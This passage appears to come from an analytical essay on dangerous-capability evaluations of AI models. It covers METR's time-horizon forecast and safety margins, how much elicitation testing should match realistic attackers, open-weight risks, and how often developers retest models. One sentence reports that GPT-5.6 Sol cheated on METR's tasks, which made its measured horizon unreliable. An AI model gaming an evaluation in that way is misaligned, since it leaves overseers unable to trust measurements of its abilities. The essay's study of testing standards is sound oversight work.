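1. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible time horizons for this model and a range of growth rates for OpenAI's models.
2. It projected each combination forward, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally before the release.
3. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded.

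The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give less than 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too low for either kind of catastrophe.

Two months after the forecast period, METR's usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, below the forecast's upper limit. But this only weakly supports the forecast, because Sol's cheating made the figure unreliable.

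The margin covers new models that continue the trend, and METR warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could break that trend. The margin doesn't directly cover better elicitation of the same model, which METR examined separately. The model improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, and two other scaffolds seemed to do worse than METR's own. OpenAI also told METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this.

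The illustrative gap distribution gives a rough idea of the remaining risk. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, raising the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours would require a log-odds gain of about 1.7. The distribution gives a 6% chance of a gap that large. The chance is probably lower, because METR had done more elicitation than the distribution assumes.

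METR also treated its forecast as a rough upper limit on real ability, which gave it a second margin, because AI agents usually do worse at messy real work than on METR's tasks. This is reasonable for judging whether a model could run an independent operation while avoiding the police, but it would be less reassuring for a narrow hacking task in which the model can check its own progress.

### How much elicitation is enough

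Anthropic's 2025 policy and OpenAI's framework both base their testing standards on what attackers could realistically do. Anthropic wanted its researchers to have enough resources to draw conclusions about realistic attackers, including their use of scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts. OpenAI aims for the high end of what it expects attackers to achieve.

There are good reasons to stop there. Testers can always try another prompt, so a duty to find the model's limit would never end. A margin wide enough to cover attacks that nobody can mount would also put burdensome protections on harmless models and block legitimate uses. When Anthropic abandoned fixed tests in 2024, it had a similar worry that they could be stricter than the actual danger required.

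The main difficulty is deciding which attacker a test should match. Suppose the spread of 0.6 in the illustrative distribution came entirely from differences between attackers. A typical attacker would raise a model's score from 30% to 49%, but the most successful of 20 independent attackers would raise it to about 75% on average. Real attackers copy one another's methods, so they aren't independent, but copying mostly helps the weaker ones catch up. A test that matches the typical attacker would therefore underestimate the one most likely to cause harm.

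Wide safety margins make the most sense for models whose weights will be public. The developer of a hosted model can respond to a new technique by adding filters, restricting access or withdrawing the model, but a developer can do none of these things once the weights are public. Anthropic noted that it might be impossible to show that a model with public weights resists misuse, because fine-tuning would probably remove its safeguards easily.

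Fine-tuning the model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, narrows the gap but only tests methods known at the time. People may still be using the weights years later, with better techniques and cheaper computing, so the margin has to cover that whole period.

A counterargument is that an old open model matters less as better ones appear, because withholding a weaker model prevents little harm if an attacker can already use a stronger one. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument. It may lower its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, as long as doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and its safeguards remain stronger than the other company's. But the argument holds only if the same attackers can already use the stronger model. If every developer expects the others to release something dangerous first, all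 their margins could shrink.

For a hosted model, it seems sensible to require testing that matches what capable, realistic attackers could do, as long as the developer keeps testing and can act on the results. A single test to that standard isn't enough for a model with open weights.

### Fixed margins and repeat tests

A fixed margin is easy to apply and easy for outsiders to check, and it works even when the developer can't withdraw the model. However, it causes false alarms. With the limit at 20%, a developer would restrict a model that scores 30%, although that model has a 77% chance of never passing the threshold, according to the calculation.

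Repeat testing allows a narrower safety margin because the margin only has to cover gains made before the next test. If the illustrative gap opens at a steady rate over two years, and each new test includes every improvement discovered so far, the mean gap grows in proportion to the time since the last test, and the standard deviation grows with the square root of that time.

| Time until the next test | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Highest acceptable score |
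|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.8 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 1 year | 0.4 | 0.42 | 33% |
| 6 months | 0.2 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 3 months | 0.1 | 0.21 | 49% |

Testing twice as often raises the limit by 13 points when the interval drops from two years to one, but by only 6 points when it drops from six months to three.

These limits allow a 5% chance in each period that a model passes the threshold unnoticed. A model that started every six-month period at its limit would have about a 19% chance of doing so at some point in two years. To keep the two-year chance at 5%, the developer would have to lower the six-month limit from 43% to about 39%.

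The table also overstates the value of repeat testing, since much of the gap may already exist on the day of release. In most of the retested pairs, the same people published both scores at about the same time. A later test doesn't help with that part of the gap unless the testers also work harder than they did the first time.

Frequent testing can make each test worse. Anthropic found that a three-month schedule forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness and better methods. It once finished an assessment three days late because the extra time allowed better elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months partly to avoid rushed work. By the table's figures, the longer interval lowers the acceptable score only slightly. If rushing raised the standard deviation for a three-month period from 0.21 to 0.35, the acceptable score would fall from 49% to 43%, no higher than with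 a careful test every six months.

A shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle to repeat testing than computing costs, which are a few thousand dollars per model for tests like AISI's narrow cyber suite. Staff have to retest old models as well as new ones.

Developers can also retest when something changes instead of waiting for a set date. Anthropic's 2025 policy combined the two approaches, calling for a full assessment when a model's performance had improved as much as it would with four times the training compute, or when six months' worth of new elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured the methods in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. A major discovery in the first week would therefore not bring the assessment forward under the six-month rule, although the officer in charge of the policy could order a test earlier.

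Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It publishes extra analyses when a new model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. A new technique that makes an old model more dangerous doesn't trigger an extra analysis, so it might go unreported until the next scheduled Risk Report.

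OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under the EU Code's criteria. Under the first exemption, OpenAI could skip an update even though a new elicitation technique has changed what the model can do, because it may not know about the change until it tests the model again.

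OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed. A light test could be a first check on each promising new technique, with a full assessment only if the score rises sharply. But the check needs enough tasks to distinguish real gains from chance. On 100 tasks, chance alone could produce a gain from 30% to 37% between two separate runs, yet that is a log-odds shift of about 0.3, or 1.5 times the mean gap the table allows for six months. A developer using such a small check would need to repeat it several times or keep a wider margin for the gains it could miss.
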